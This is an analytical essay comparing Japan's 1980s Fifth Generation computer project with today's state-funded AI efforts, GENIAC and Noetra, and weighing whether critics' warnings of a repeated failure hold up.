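# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a warning against GENIAC and state-funded domestic AI

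## What does the warning say, and who gives it?

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese state research programme that ran from 1982 into the early 1990s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it to develop computers that would reason from facts and rules, carrying out many logical steps in parallel. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo did the work with staff from Japan's computer manufacturers. MITI ended the project after ten years and $400 million. Tech Monitor reported that week that the ministry had admitted missing its goal of a machine that solves problems by inference as people do.

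Japan is now paying for domestic AI again, and some critics fear a second failure of the same kind. The Japanese phrase 第五世代の二の舞 (*daigo sedai no ni no mai*), "repeating the Fifth Generation's mistake", describes their fear. *Ni no mai* literally means "the second dance" and is an idiom for making a mistake that somebody else has already made.

### GENIAC and Noetra

Two current efforts are the likely targets. One is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which began in February 2024 and supports many developers of foundation models. These are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses; a large language model (LLM) is one trained mainly on text. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which succeeded MITI in 2001, runs GENIAC with NEDO, a public agency that commissions and funds much of the ministry's research. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (鶴岡, 2025), a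 set of slides from METI's AI industry strategy office, describes how GENIAC helps developers obtain computing power, use data that other companies hold, and meet other developers in Japan and abroad.

SoftBank, the telecoms and technology group, led the creation of Noetra, a single company backed by 44 firms and organisations. METI announced on 30 June 2026 that it had selected Noetra to develop domestic AI, with about ¥390 billion of state money in the current fiscal year, according to TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026). Noetra plans to build a multimodal foundation model, which handles images, sound and other inputs as well as text. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) names robots and industrial automation as the model's main uses.

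Both belong to a wider push for sovereign AI. Atsushi Sumikawa defines this in Asia Times as a country's ability to develop and sustain its own models, data systems and computing while relying as little as possible on foreign providers. People disagree about how much reliance is acceptable, since nearly every such effort, including Japan's, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

### Tomabechi's broadcast

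The clearest dated use of the comparison comes from Hideto Tomabechi, a cognitive scientist who devoted the 20 August 2026 episode of his weekly late-night programme on the Tokyo radio station InterFM to the history of AI in Japan. He took part in the Fifth Generation project from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where he worked on machine translation, and was often at ICOT's offices. InterFM summarised his argument the next day in *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026).

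Tomabechi argues that mathematics and methods for handling knowledge should come first, then an algorithm, and only then the hardware that the algorithm needs. In Japan, he says, budgets go more readily to things people can see, so the hardware easily becomes the purpose. His example is the Fifth Generation project, in which a question about software gradually turned into a question about building machines, and the state paid for machines designed to run one programming language as fast as possible.

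That language was Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer draws the conclusions, an approach called logic programming. Prolog uses first-order predicate logic, which covers statements about things and the relations between them, but not statements about the relations themselves. Tomabechi points out that people constantly reason about relations, and he thinks LLMs have learned to do so too, though nobody taught them logic explicitly. He would have used LISP, the language his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used, which he thinks can express such higher-order statements.

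This part of the case is weaker than the part about budgets. Tomabechi himself says that generative AI grew out of neural networks with many layers, which he and his colleagues were already studying in the 1980s, and an enormous increase in computing power. Switching from Prolog to LISP would not have brought Japan closer to either. ICOT also concentrated on languages and programming methods, and its special machines played a supporting role, so it is harder to describe the whole effort as hardware for its own sake. Neither objection affects the budget argument, which is about what officials find easy to fund, whatever the technology.

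Tomabechi criticises a habit of Japanese funding and does not name a current programme. He mentions large new investments in AI and asks whether "domestic AI" or a "domestic computer" refers to the chips, the operating system, the middleware, the model, or all of them. He argues that making the physical box in Japan does not make the technology Japanese. Listeners who had read about Noetra a few weeks earlier may have made the connection, but the station's summary does not mention Noetra, GENIAC, or the phrase *ni no mai*. It is not obvious that either programme breaks his rule, since a company that buys processors to train a known type of model has its algorithm before its hardware.

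His judgement of the old project is mixed, too. He credits it with alarming the United States and Europe into starting large AI programmes. He puts its budget at ¥10 billion to ¥15 billion a year, which implies a total well above the one Tech Monitor gave.

A single broadcast shows that the warning exists. How common it is in Japan remains an open question.

### Other lessons from the same project

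People who recall the Fifth Generation project do not always mean it as a warning. *我が国におけるＡＩ関連研究開発の取組*, a chapter of the June 2024 white paper from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), covers the project in one sentence. According to the chapter, the work helped bring about the country's second AI boom, universities and companies trained many people, and the boom faded as the limits of practical use became clear. Four pages later, the chapter introduces GENIAC and its first seven recipients without comparing GENIAC to the Fifth Generation project.

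The same chapter includes an interview with Daisuke Okanohara, research chief of the AI company Preferred Networks, whose subsidiary Preferred Elements was one of those seven. Okanohara accepts that AI has gone through repeated rounds of inflated hope and disappointment, and that another may come, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion to the critics. He argues that because AI is improving exponentially, an idea that was too hard in the past may work today, and he wants Japanese researchers to be free to try it without worrying about what others will think. He has an obvious interest in public support for AI, but his point is fair, because an early failure can mean that the timing was wrong.

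*Japan's New AI Computer Project*, an undated note from the American consultancy Cutter, makes a comparison closer to METI's present work, between the 1980s project and an AI supercomputer from AIST, a research institute under METI. It focuses on how rivals react, since the US government responded to the Fifth Generation project with grants for American companies. Tokyo Weekender, an English-language magazine, treats the project as a missed chance, on the theory that its success would have brought AI thirty years earlier.

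### Critics who do without the Fifth Generation

Much of the criticism of Japan's current spending does not draw on the 1980s. The sharpest attack on Noetra is FACTA's *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), from the monthly business magazine's September issue. The headline describes Noetra as national-policy AI that inspires only a foreboding of regret, and mentions the need to reconcile the interests of its 44 backers. The article opens with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visiting Tokyo in July. Crowds gather outside the pub where he is dining with chip executives, the press coverage is adoring, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, applauds as loudly as anyone at an event on AI for robots the next day. Neither the headline nor the opening mentions the Fifth Generation project.

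Other critics worry about cost and scale. In January 2026 Kwaak (2026), in *Japan doubles down on high-risk AI infrastructure bets amid long odds*, was sceptical of the billions in public money that the draft budget set aside for chipmaking and AI models. By November the estimated cost of Noetra's project had risen from ¥1 trillion to ¥1.8 trillion, according to a Nikkei Asia report that 孙 (2026) relayed in *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Noetra is buying 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. In the same article, Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute considers fewer than 30,000 far too few for a model that is meant to control robots and has trillions of parameters (adjustable numbers). The company would need processors for initial training, handling video, generating artificial data and running simulations, and it would have to keep some free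 for Japanese developers who want to adapt the model.

Hiyane and Tomabechi both have doubts about state AI, but for different reasons. Tomabechi fears that Japan cares too much about equipment, while Hiyane thinks Noetra will not have enough of it. Addressing one complaint could make the other worse.

In Asia Times, Sumikawa lists a different set of problems. METI itself projects a shortfall of 3.2 million workers in AI and robotics by 2040. Japanese training text is scarce compared with English or Chinese, partly because Japan has no large social network of its own, and dependence on Nvidia could leave a "sovereign" system exposed to foreign control. These problems would exist even if the comparison with the 1980s were wrong, and they aren't evidence for it.

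### Why anyone would reach for a project from 1982

The case for using the precedent rests on three similarities: the ministry, the field and the ambition.

The ministry is the strongest of them. MITI is now called METI, and a critic can think that a ministry's way of working can outlast a technology without believing that LLMs resemble Prolog. Officials still have to choose what to support, persuade the finance ministry, bring companies in and decide what counts as success. If the Fifth Generation project failed because of how officials did those things, its failure is relevant to whatever the ministry funds next. Tomabechi's remark about visible hardware is an argument of this kind.

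The ambition is also similar, as planning documents from both periods describe a turning point in technology and say the state should act on it. In March 1982, JIPDEC's *第5世代のコンピュータ* (1982) presented the computer as the central nervous system of society and announced a great change in social forms that had lasted since the first industrial revolution. JIPDEC was a public computing body, and a subsidy from bicycle-race betting helped pay for the study. In February 2026, a government working group began its discussions with 内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a briefing from the Cabinet Office and METI that calls for larger strategic investment in AI and semiconductors to transform the structure of industry. The officials also see the contest changing in Japan's favour, from a race to train on the most web data to a race to combine AI with the data and know-how of factories, hospitals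 and building sites.

But the mood has changed. 鶴岡's slides begin with Japan's small part in the internet revolution and its "digital deficit", the excess of payments abroad for digital services over earnings from them, which reached ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. More dependence on foreign AI could widen it. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank for the job, calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). Supporters can fairly answer that catching up with a technology already in use is a different task from inventing the next kind of computer. Critics can reply that calling a project a "last chance" makes it hard to cancel.

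At most, the argument is a reason to look closely at the old project. One failure cannot show how often such programmes fail, and the people who ran this one left the ministry long ago.

### Five claims inside one warning

The warning combines at least five claims about what went wrong, although the phrase "repeating the Fifth Generation's mistake" assumes that there was only one. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a programme might choose the right technology and still find no customers, or promise far too much and still train a generation of engineers.

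1. The state picks the wrong technology. Tomabechi makes this claim about Prolog. It is more serious if officials tied themselves to one approach early and had good reason at the time to doubt it; hindsight alone proves little.

2. The state builds machines nobody buys. Tech Monitor reported that most of the participants, who included all the big Japanese computer makers, built one-off prototypes and never put them into production. MITI planned to give the software away, but it would have been of little value unless somebody paid to convert it for machines on the market. The equivalent today would be a model that Japanese companies praise and do not use.

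3. The state relies on established firms. The manufacturers that supplied ICOT's staff were also its members. Large companies may join a national project to stay on good terms with the ministry, or to keep an eye on one another, without much wanting the result. FACTA's interest in the competing interests of 44 backers comes close to this claim. There is a reply, though: big manufacturers are also the likeliest customers for a robot model, so their presence might protect a programme against the second failing.

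4. The state promises too much. MITI's stated goal was a computer that would reason as people do, and against that standard a good deal of respectable research could look like defeat. Anyone who tests this claim has to separate what the project achieved from what its sponsors had led people to expect.

5. The state cannot stop or change course. MITI planned the Fifth Generation project for ten years, and work went on beyond them. Long plans are not a fault in themselves, since basic research needs time. The fault would lie in a programme with no point at which officials could cut the money or redirect it, or with such points on paper and nobody willing to use them. A cost estimate that rises by ¥800 billion before construction has begun, as Noetra's has, is an early occasion to find out which kind of programme METI is running.

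## What did the Fifth Generation project try to build, and how far did it fail?

The computers of 1982 were built for arithmetic and ran programs one instruction at a time. This design dated from when electronic parts were bulky, unreliable and expensive, so engineers kept the hardware simple and left the rest to software. JIPDEC's planners thought keeping the hardware simple no longer made sense. Chips were becoming cheap enough to use in large numbers, and the speed of light limited how fast any one of them could run. People also wanted computers to handle text, speech and pictures, which the old design did badly.

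The planners proposed a machine whose basic operation would be a step of logical reasoning. About a thousand processors would share the work to make the machine fast enough to be useful.

### Rules, queries and inferences

The project's official final evaluation, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト最終評価報告書* (1993), has an example about cider. American cider contains no alcohol, British cider does, and Japan does not tax drinks without alcohol. A simplified version in Prolog looks like this:

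```
drink(american_cider).
drink(british_cider).
alcohol_free(american_cider).
untaxed(X) :- drink(X), alcohol_free(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. The fourth is a rule that X is untaxed if X is a drink and X is alcohol-free. A user can enter the query `untaxed(X)` to find out what is untaxed.

The computer finds the rule that matches the query and replaces the query with the two conditions on the right. It matches `drink(X)` with the first fact, so X becomes American cider. It then looks for `alcohol_free(american_cider)`, finds it, and returns American cider after three matches. If the user wants more answers, the computer goes back and tries British cider, but finds no fact listing it as alcohol-free. The programmer has described the tax rule without writing any instructions for the search.

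JIPDEC's 1982 plan measured speed in logical inferences, or reasoning steps, per second (LIPS). The planners estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each inference, and that existing machines reached 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. They wanted 100 million to 1 billion LIPS.

The project used many processors so that separate checks could run at the same time. For example, one could check American cider while another checked British cider. Real programs are harder to divide, because one step often needs the result of another that has not finished, and sending data between processors takes time. Much of ICOT's research was about this problem.

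### The machines and their language

ICOT began with the PSI, a personal machine on which researchers could write logic programs. The PSI carried out one inference at a time. ICOT then linked 64 processors in an experimental machine called the Multi-PSI. The final machines were the parallel inference machines, or PIMs. Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Oki and Toshiba each built a different model. The largest had 512 processors, two had 256 and two had only 16.

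All five machines ran the same language, KL1, and an operating system written in it. KL1 grew out of Guarded Horn Clauses, a language Kazunori Ueda designed within the project in the mid-1980s. Prolog tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another, whereas a KL1 program checks a condition before choosing a rule and then cannot go back. Each goal acts as a small process that waits for the data it needs, which removes many of the timing errors that make parallel programs hard to write. But programmers had to write their own code for the kind of search that Prolog does automatically.

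Tomabechi's complaint about Prolog fits the project's early years better than its later ones, because ICOT later switched to a different logic programming language.

### What the planners promised

In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the planners themselves expected the machine's intelligence "to approach that of a human being". They hoped to finish prototypes by 1990 and see the computers widely used during the 1990s. The benefits they listed included higher productivity in farming, fishing and offices, lower energy use, help for an ageing society, and fewer misunderstandings between nations thanks to automatic translation.

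The March 1982 plan was more careful. It cut 26 research themes to ten, warned that there was little basic research to build on, and expected much trial and error. It also split the work into three phases, with a review before each new set of targets. But many of the targets were still for a useful product. The translation system, for example, was to cost no more than 30% as much as human translators.

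Some goals were still being publicised after ICOT had moved its research away from them. When MITI approved the final phase, Tech Monitor reported that the prototype would have 1,000 processors, run 500 times as fast as the best mainframes and interpret human speech. But according to the final evaluation, ICOT had already shifted its interface research towards written language and knowledge representation by the middle of the project.

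### Targets and results

| Part of the system | Target in the 1982 plan | Position in the 1993 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Slightly over 150 million at peak |
| Processors | About 1,000 | 512 in the largest machine |
| Speech input | 50,000 words, with 95% word recognition | No finished interface |
| Translation | 100,000 words, with 90% accuracy | Grammar tools and a Japanese dictionary of about 100,000 words; no translation system among the main applications |
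| Knowledge storage | Up to 100–1,000 gigabytes, with searches taking a few seconds | Parallel database software; the PIM's file system took the place of a separate machine |
| Expert advice | At least 10,000 rules, in fields such as medical diagnosis | Experimental systems, including one for criminal law |

The evaluators sat on a committee whose job was to promote the research, and they graded it generously. They compared the machines' 150 million logical inferences per second with the lower end of the target range, 100 million, and left out the upper end, which was more than six times what the machines achieved. They reported over 1,000 processors by adding together those in all five models. They also counted the knowledge-base machine as a success because the parallel inference machine had a file system.

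Still, the parallel reasoning worked, even on fairly difficult programs. MGTP, a theorem prover, ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and it settled some open questions in algebra that a Canadian mathematician had posed. HELIC-II, a legal reasoning system, compared new criminal cases with precedents. One search took over two hours on a single processor and about three minutes on 64. The system also answered some questions from Japan's bar examination.

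Other results were more modest. A program for checking circuit designs ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors, and one for comparing proteins about 85 times as fast. GDCC, a language for solving equations, ran only about six times as fast on 16 processors. On its slowest benchmark, a rival program took 90 minutes on one processor, while GDCC took 443 minutes on one and 79 on twelve.

Tech Monitor is therefore right to call the project a failure, but that verdict is incomplete. ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target and built working parallel software. It fell far short of the everyday uses that had made the project attractive.

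### What it cost

The project's official cost was about ¥54 billion between April 1982 and March 1993, a figure also given by the IPSJ Computer Museum, which is run by Japan's information processing society. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts it at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies an exchange rate of ¥130 to the dollar. The familiar figure of $400 million is this amount rounded.

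Tomabechi's ¥10 billion to ¥15 billion a year would come to two or three times that total, which averages about ¥4.9 billion a year. But spending was heavier towards the end. Tech Monitor reported that MITI would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. At Ishikawa's exchange rate, that is roughly ¥8 billion to ¥10 billion a year, depending on whether the period covers four years or three. Tomabechi's lower figure may therefore be a fair recollection of the peak.

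Accounts of the staff's size differ even more. Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers, while The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* says thousands of researchers joined from Japan's leading chip companies. Part of the gap may come from counting the manufacturers' own employees. ICOT itself was fairly small, and stories of an enormous national mobilisation exaggerate its failure.

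### Logic without enough knowledge

The 1982 planners listed learning, along with inference and association, among the basic functions of the new computer, and wanted it to acquire knowledge semi-automatically. It is therefore too simple to say that Japan chose logic when it should have chosen learning from data. Eleven years later, the evaluators reported theoretical work on learning but placed learning and pattern recognition among the fields that still lay ahead.

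ICOT's work on language shows most clearly what went wrong. Until about the middle of the project, its researchers built systems that could hold a conversation using selected example sentences. They found that to follow a conversation, a computer needed grammar and an enormous amount of background knowledge about the subject and the world around it. Speech and images raised the same difficulty.

A logic machine can use such knowledge, but somebody has to supply it. In the cider example, a person must state that American cider is alcohol-free and that it is a drink. ICOT decided that it could not collect all the knowledge a general system would need. It hoped that a Japanese electronic dictionary project and Cyc, an American attempt to write down encyclopaedic knowledge, would provide it. Cyc belonged to a rival research consortium, MCC, which American companies had formed partly in response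 to the Fifth Generation project.

LLMs learn much of this background from text, without anyone writing it out as rules, so in hindsight the criticism of logic is sound. It is less fair to the planners of 1982, who lacked the digital text and computing power to train anything like an LLM. By the middle of the project they had more reason to doubt the approach, because their own experiments had exposed the problem.

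This also bears on the charge that the state cannot change course. ICOT reviewed its work and dropped a good deal of it, including the speech and image systems, and added genetics and law, which were not in the original plan. But it dropped the work furthest from logic and parallel processing and kept the closest. The reviews led to changes in the programme's details, but there is little sign that anyone used them to question its central idea.

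### Special machines and ordinary processors

The PIM's speed of 150 million LIPS makes the argument about hardware look weaker than it is. The evaluators equated that speed with about 6 billion ordinary instructions a second. That is about 12 million for each of the 512 processors, fewer than a good workstation could execute in 1992. Instruction counts on different machines are only roughly comparable, but these show that the PIM was fast because it had many processors, not because each one was exceptionally fast.

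On a single PIM processor, MGTP ran two to five times as fast as OTTER, the leading American theorem prover, did on a Sun workstation. But the Japanese researchers had also invented a better method of searching for proofs, which greatly reduced the memory and calculation needed, so the hardware alone did not produce this lead.

Special processors had made more sense in 1982, when no ordinary machine ran logic programs well. But they had to compete with mass-produced chips, which improved every year without the project having to pay for it. By 1993 the evaluators noted that parallel computers were reaching the market one after another. They wanted the project's software moved onto these machines, and MITI began a two-year programme to do it.

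The need for that programme shows that the special machines had kept people from using ICOT's software. Most of ICOT's early language tools were written in a language that ran only on the PSI, so researchers elsewhere could not use them until engineers had converted them for ordinary Unix computers.

### Prototypes without customers

The manufacturers put no PIM into production, and none of this explains why by itself. The plan called for prototypes, so stopping there was not in itself a failure. But the manufacturers had little reason to go further, because they would have been selling an unfamiliar machine with few programs and a language that hardly any customer knew.

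Few customers helped plan the project. Nearly all 22 members of the main planning committee of 1980 came from universities, research bodies and companies that made computers or communications equipment. Only Fuji Bank and Mitsui Engineering & Shipbuilding represented ordinary business customers. The ten-member task group included neither, and half its members came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's own research institute.

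The March 1982 plan asked for users to take part, but the evaluators explain that ICOT's researchers built the applications mainly to test the underlying technology. That is a sensible way to do research, but it meant that no lawyer or chip designer was waiting for the results or complaining when they were late.

The project's weak links to users explain its lack of products better than its choice of logic programming does, because even a limited reasoning system can sell if it solves a problem somebody has. Weak links to users do not explain the missing speech interface, which was held back by a lack of knowledge.

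### Was it basic research?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject judging the project by its commercial results. In their view, its main aim was publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, and it was never meant to raise Japan's industrial competitiveness.

The planning documents only partly support this defence. JIPDEC did write about leading the world in new technology and making an international contribution, and a project to create a new kind of computer was bound to involve basic research. But JIPDEC's interim report of June 1980 already described computers for practical use in the 1990s, and the 1981 report said that the work would help Japan meet international competition, make its computer industry more creative and give the country bargaining power. Competitiveness was plainly one of the goals, so the defence describes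 what ICOT became more accurately than what MITI originally intended.

As research, the project has a respectable record. Its programmers wrote large, working parallel programs in KL1, a logic language. The first version of the project's operating system, about 44,000 lines long, was ready roughly six months after the Multi-PSI. The evaluators estimated that the circuit-checking program took about three months of one person's work, less than a tenth of the usual effort for parallel software. These comparisons are the project's own and probably favour it.

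ICOT was also unusually open. *제5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황혜란, 1992), a Korean appraisal, recorded the Japanese government's June 1992 announcement that it would release the results to everyone, in Japan and abroad. By then, foreign researchers had been visiting ICOT and working on joint projects for years. Gilles Kahn of INRIA, the French national computing institute, gave the evaluators' view that before the project, Europeans could see Japan's technology but not its researchers' faces.

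The claim that the project trained engineers is plausible but hard to measure. Around 100 young engineers worked on it, in a demanding setting with good international contacts, and others worked on related problems at universities and companies. Measuring how much Japan gained would require tracing their later careers, not just counting them.

Foreign observers may also have judged ICOT by the wrong standard. In *The Next Generation Computer*, a research project at the University of Tokyo, Donahue argues that "AI" did not mean quite the same thing in Japan and the United States. American visitors looked for their own concerns in ICOT's work, did not find them, and failed to see that the Japanese had different aims. The question also arose in Japan, where the information processing society's journal, 情報処理, included *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* in a series on the project's results and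 unfinished business in May 1996.

Donahue's argument helps explain why American researchers were disappointed, but it explains less well why the project missed its targets in speech and translation, which the Japanese planners had set themselves.

### The opposite lesson

The same history can also be used against critics of state funding. On this reading, Japan fell behind in AI because it cut research after the project ended, mistakenly treating one disappointing programme as proof that the whole field was a dead end.

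The project ended gradually. The two-year programme to convert the software ran until March 1995. In May 1992, before ICOT had presented its final results, a founding committee was already discussing ten years of research for Real World Computing, the successor that some called the sixth generation.

There is some evidence for a later retreat, but it is thin. MEXT's *AI R&D in Japan*, the English version of the white paper chapter, skips from the end of the second AI boom to the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. The first of the national AI research centres it describes opened in 2015, and the government's AI technology strategy followed in 2017. This leaves a gap of some twenty years, but the history is short and omits other work, including Real World Computing. Showing that cuts caused the decline would require yearly figures for Japanese spending on AI in the 1990s and 2000s, compared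 with those of the countries that moved ahead.

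## Does GENIAC repeat the design of the Fifth Generation project?

GENIAC has no counterpart to ICOT, which gathered engineers from rival manufacturers to work on one family of machines. Instead, METI and NEDO hold open calls in which companies and universities propose models of their own design. The state pays part of the cost of renting computers for about six months. The teams remain competitors and have to apply again for more money.

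### How the programme works

The "post-5G" fund, which pays for GENIAC, uses the same procedure for all proposals. METI first checks whether a proposal fits its policy, and then a committee set up by NEDO examines the technology. A METI panel reviewed the fund in *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 中間評価報告書* (2026), an interim evaluation. Most of the fund's money goes to chips. About ¥1.7 trillion of its ¥2.78 trillion budget up to fiscal 2025 was for a single chipmaker, Rapidus.

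GENIAC's main subsidy pays for time on GPUs, the processors that train AI models. Under the pricing rules METI issued in 2024, developers had to rent the same number of GPU servers for the whole period and pay for them even when they were idle, so a team that was not ready on the first day wasted money.

| Round | Development period | Projects | Share of eligible costs the state pays |
|---|---|---|---|
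| 1 | February–August 2024 | 10 | All for start-ups, small firms and similar bodies; half for large companies |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 19 | Two-thirds for small firms; half for large companies |
| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | 24 | As in round 2 |
| 4 | Fiscal 2026 | 16 | As in round 2 |

The first seven winners shared ¥8.4 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024), or ¥1.2 billion each on average. Three more joined the round later. Slides by METI's 杉之尾 show that the government had set aside ¥29 billion for AI development in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. That is more than half the official cost of the entire Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation. NEDO's lists for rounds three and four give the developers and their themes, but not the amounts awarded.

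GENIAC also pays for data. In one project, the robot makers Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data from manual factory work, according to METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026). In May 2026 the ministry added nine one-year projects to make industrial data "AI-ready", meaning labelled and organised so that a model can use it. At the same time it chose two projects, lasting up to three years, on robotics foundation models, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026).

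One of the nine data projects addresses ICOT's old problem of collecting background knowledge. Stockmark, a Tokyo AI company, is developing software that interviews experienced workers and turns what they know into text.

The ministry also brings developers and customers together. A matching event in January 2025 drew 30 companies and about 160 people, including investors, according to METI (2026).

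### Why METI wants domestic models

Officials often begin their case for GENIAC with Japan's digital deficit. 秋元 (2025), in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, a set of METI slides, warns that it could reach about ¥10 trillion by 2030, more than Japan spends on imported crude oil. The projection assumes that the growth of 2020–2023 continues. The deficit includes cloud services, online advertising, and licences for music and video, most of which a Japanese LLM would not replace. In the first round, the subsidy paid for computing from Google and Microsoft. Later rounds let developers choose any provider. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is using the Japanese company Sakura Internet for its round-four project.

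Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better reason for funding domestic AI, since a supplier abroad can raise its prices or withdraw a service. But several GENIAC teams start from models that foreign companies have released for anyone to download. ELYZA, for example, built on Meta's Llama. This is safer than relying on an online service because nobody can take back a downloaded model, but the developer still depends on foreign companies to release newer ones.

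The argument about the Japanese language mattered most in 2024, when many teams were building general Japanese LLMs. By round four, METI classed only Sakana AI's project under "language", and the other 15 covered fields such as surgery, construction, finance and drug discovery. The ministry now puts more weight on workplace data, which it says makes up 60% of the data circulating worldwide. Workplace data is a more convincing argument for domestic developers, because a foreign company can train on Japanese websites but cannot easily get a Japanese factory's maintenance records.

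METI also wanted to train engineers, and described round one as building developers' basic strength. The University of Tokyo's project had a team of 229 and a wider community of more than 3,000, according to METI (2024). ICOT had around 100 young engineers. Comparing ICOT with the wider community overstates the difference, because people can join an online community without training a model.

### Many designs, one broad approach

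MITI committed the Fifth Generation project to logic programming, but officials have not chosen a single design for GENIAC. Some teams trained models from scratch, while others adapted existing ones or combined several. Rakuten, the online retailer, proposed a memory system to avoid the heavy computing resources that the Transformer, the standard LLM design, needs to handle long texts. At the round-three launch, Nomura Research Institute said it planned to work with several open models so that it would not depend on any one of them (METI, 2025).

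One GENIAC project resembled ICOT's work. Fujitsu, which had built one of the parallel inference machines, developed a model that turned text into a graph of facts and another that reasoned over the graph. Fujitsu reported world-class results in Japanese knowledge processing, but the interim evaluation lists the project among those that missed their targets. This did not set back the other nine teams in the round, whereas at ICOT a failure of logic programming affected nearly everything.

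All the teams do assume that training or adapting a foundation model is worth the cost. If customers come to prefer foreign models with a few instructions added, many of GENIAC's projects could fail together.

Renting standard chips also avoids the PIM's trouble keeping up with ordinary processors, because developers can rent better GPUs in the next round when they become available.

For the robotics projects, by contrast, METI (2026) subsidises machinery and wages as well as computing, sets no upper limit on the budget, and allows up to three years if outside experts approve. One team plans to develop a two-legged Japanese humanoid and the model that controls it. According to NEDO's outline, the team aims to collect 10,000 hours of data from 30 robots by August 2027 and 150,000 hours from 200 robots by September 2029, and hopes to start selling the system in fiscal 2030. Tomabechi's worry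 about officials who prefer hardware they can see applies much more to these projects than to a subsidy for renting GPUs. However, the call requires trials where the robots will work, which ICOT never had to arrange.

### Are there any customers?

GENIAC's developers have more contact with users than ICOT did. Some of them are users themselves. For example, Mercari, an online marketplace, is training a search model on more than four billion of its own listing records. In other projects, a customer supplies the data or tests the result.

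Evidence that customers are paying is much harder to find. At one matching event, a developer named Kinoshita told METI that many companies were ready to discuss having their own LLMs, but he was there to sell such models. In the long term, METI aims for at least half the technologies across the fund to reach practical use about three years after each project ends, which would be August 2027 for GENIAC's first round. METI says it expects to meet the target but gives no figure for progress so far.

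METI also awards prizes for using AI. The air-conditioner maker Daikin and Fairy Devices won first place in one category for a system that assists less experienced workers, and the taxi operator Miraito won another category with newmo for using AI to answer calls. These companies have real problems to solve, but the categories called for domestic foundation models, so the awards do not show what a company would choose if it could use any model and had no prize to win.

 

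Hideki Wakabayashi of Kumamoto University, a specialist on the evaluation panel, wanted METI to judge projects by sales and gross profit. The ministry replied that it must keep such figures confidential. METI could still publish totals for a whole round, which would reveal little about any one company.

### Who wins, and what they would have built anyway

GENIAC relies less on established manufacturers than the Fifth Generation project did, because start-ups do much of the work. Ten of the 16 winners in round four had not won computing support in the first three rounds. But ABEJA, an AI company, has won in all four rounds, and so has the Preferred group, through two of its companies.

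Wakabayashi thought selectors across the fund often knew too little about small and medium-sized firms and tended to favour large ones. METI disagreed and pointed to the many smaller winners. GENIAC's lists of winners mostly support METI, but they omit unsuccessful applicants.

It is less clear how much the subsidy changed. NTT and NEC were already offering compact LLMs by July 2024, according to Asahi Kasei's *業務特化型に活路を見出す日本の生成AI* (2024), and neither company appears among GENIAC's computing projects. Large Japanese companies were evidently willing to build models without this support. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, won a GENIAC robotics grant in September 2026, which it announced in *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). It already had the Sarashina models and some of Japan's largest computing facilities, so it might well have done the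 work without the grant.

The case is stronger for a small start-up that could not have paid for months of GPU time. METI could measure the effect by comparing what the winners built with what applicants who narrowly missed selection built.

### Promises and results

METI has large ambitions for AI. Its robotics strategy aims for more than 30% of a world market that it expects to reach ¥60 trillion in 2040. GENIAC's individual projects have narrower goals, so it is easier to see when one fails.

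By the June 2026 evaluation, 22 of the 29 finished projects (76%) had met their targets, compared with a goal of 80% for the whole fund. Five of the ten projects in round one met their targets, as did 17 of the 19 in round two, and all 24 in round three were on plan. The teams may have improved or learned to propose safer targets. Developers set their own interim milestones, which METI does not publish.

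The missed targets suggest that the assessors were not simply generous. ELYZA said its model had surpassed GPT-4, and other developers gave Sakana AI an award for its new model, yet both projects are on the list of failures. METI blames missed targets across the fund on outside events and does not explain each case.

GENIAC's early comparisons with foreign models used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now outdated. In 2024, Stockmark presented a 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that it said greatly reduced false answers. The University of Tokyo's team said its Tanuki model led Japanese models in conversation and writing. In 2026 METI was still highlighting a 100-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o in Japanese, but it didn't name the test, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The evaluation contains no comparison with the leading models of 2026. Beating GPT-4o shows that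 a Japanese team can train a capable LLM, but not that anyone should choose the Japanese model over a current one.

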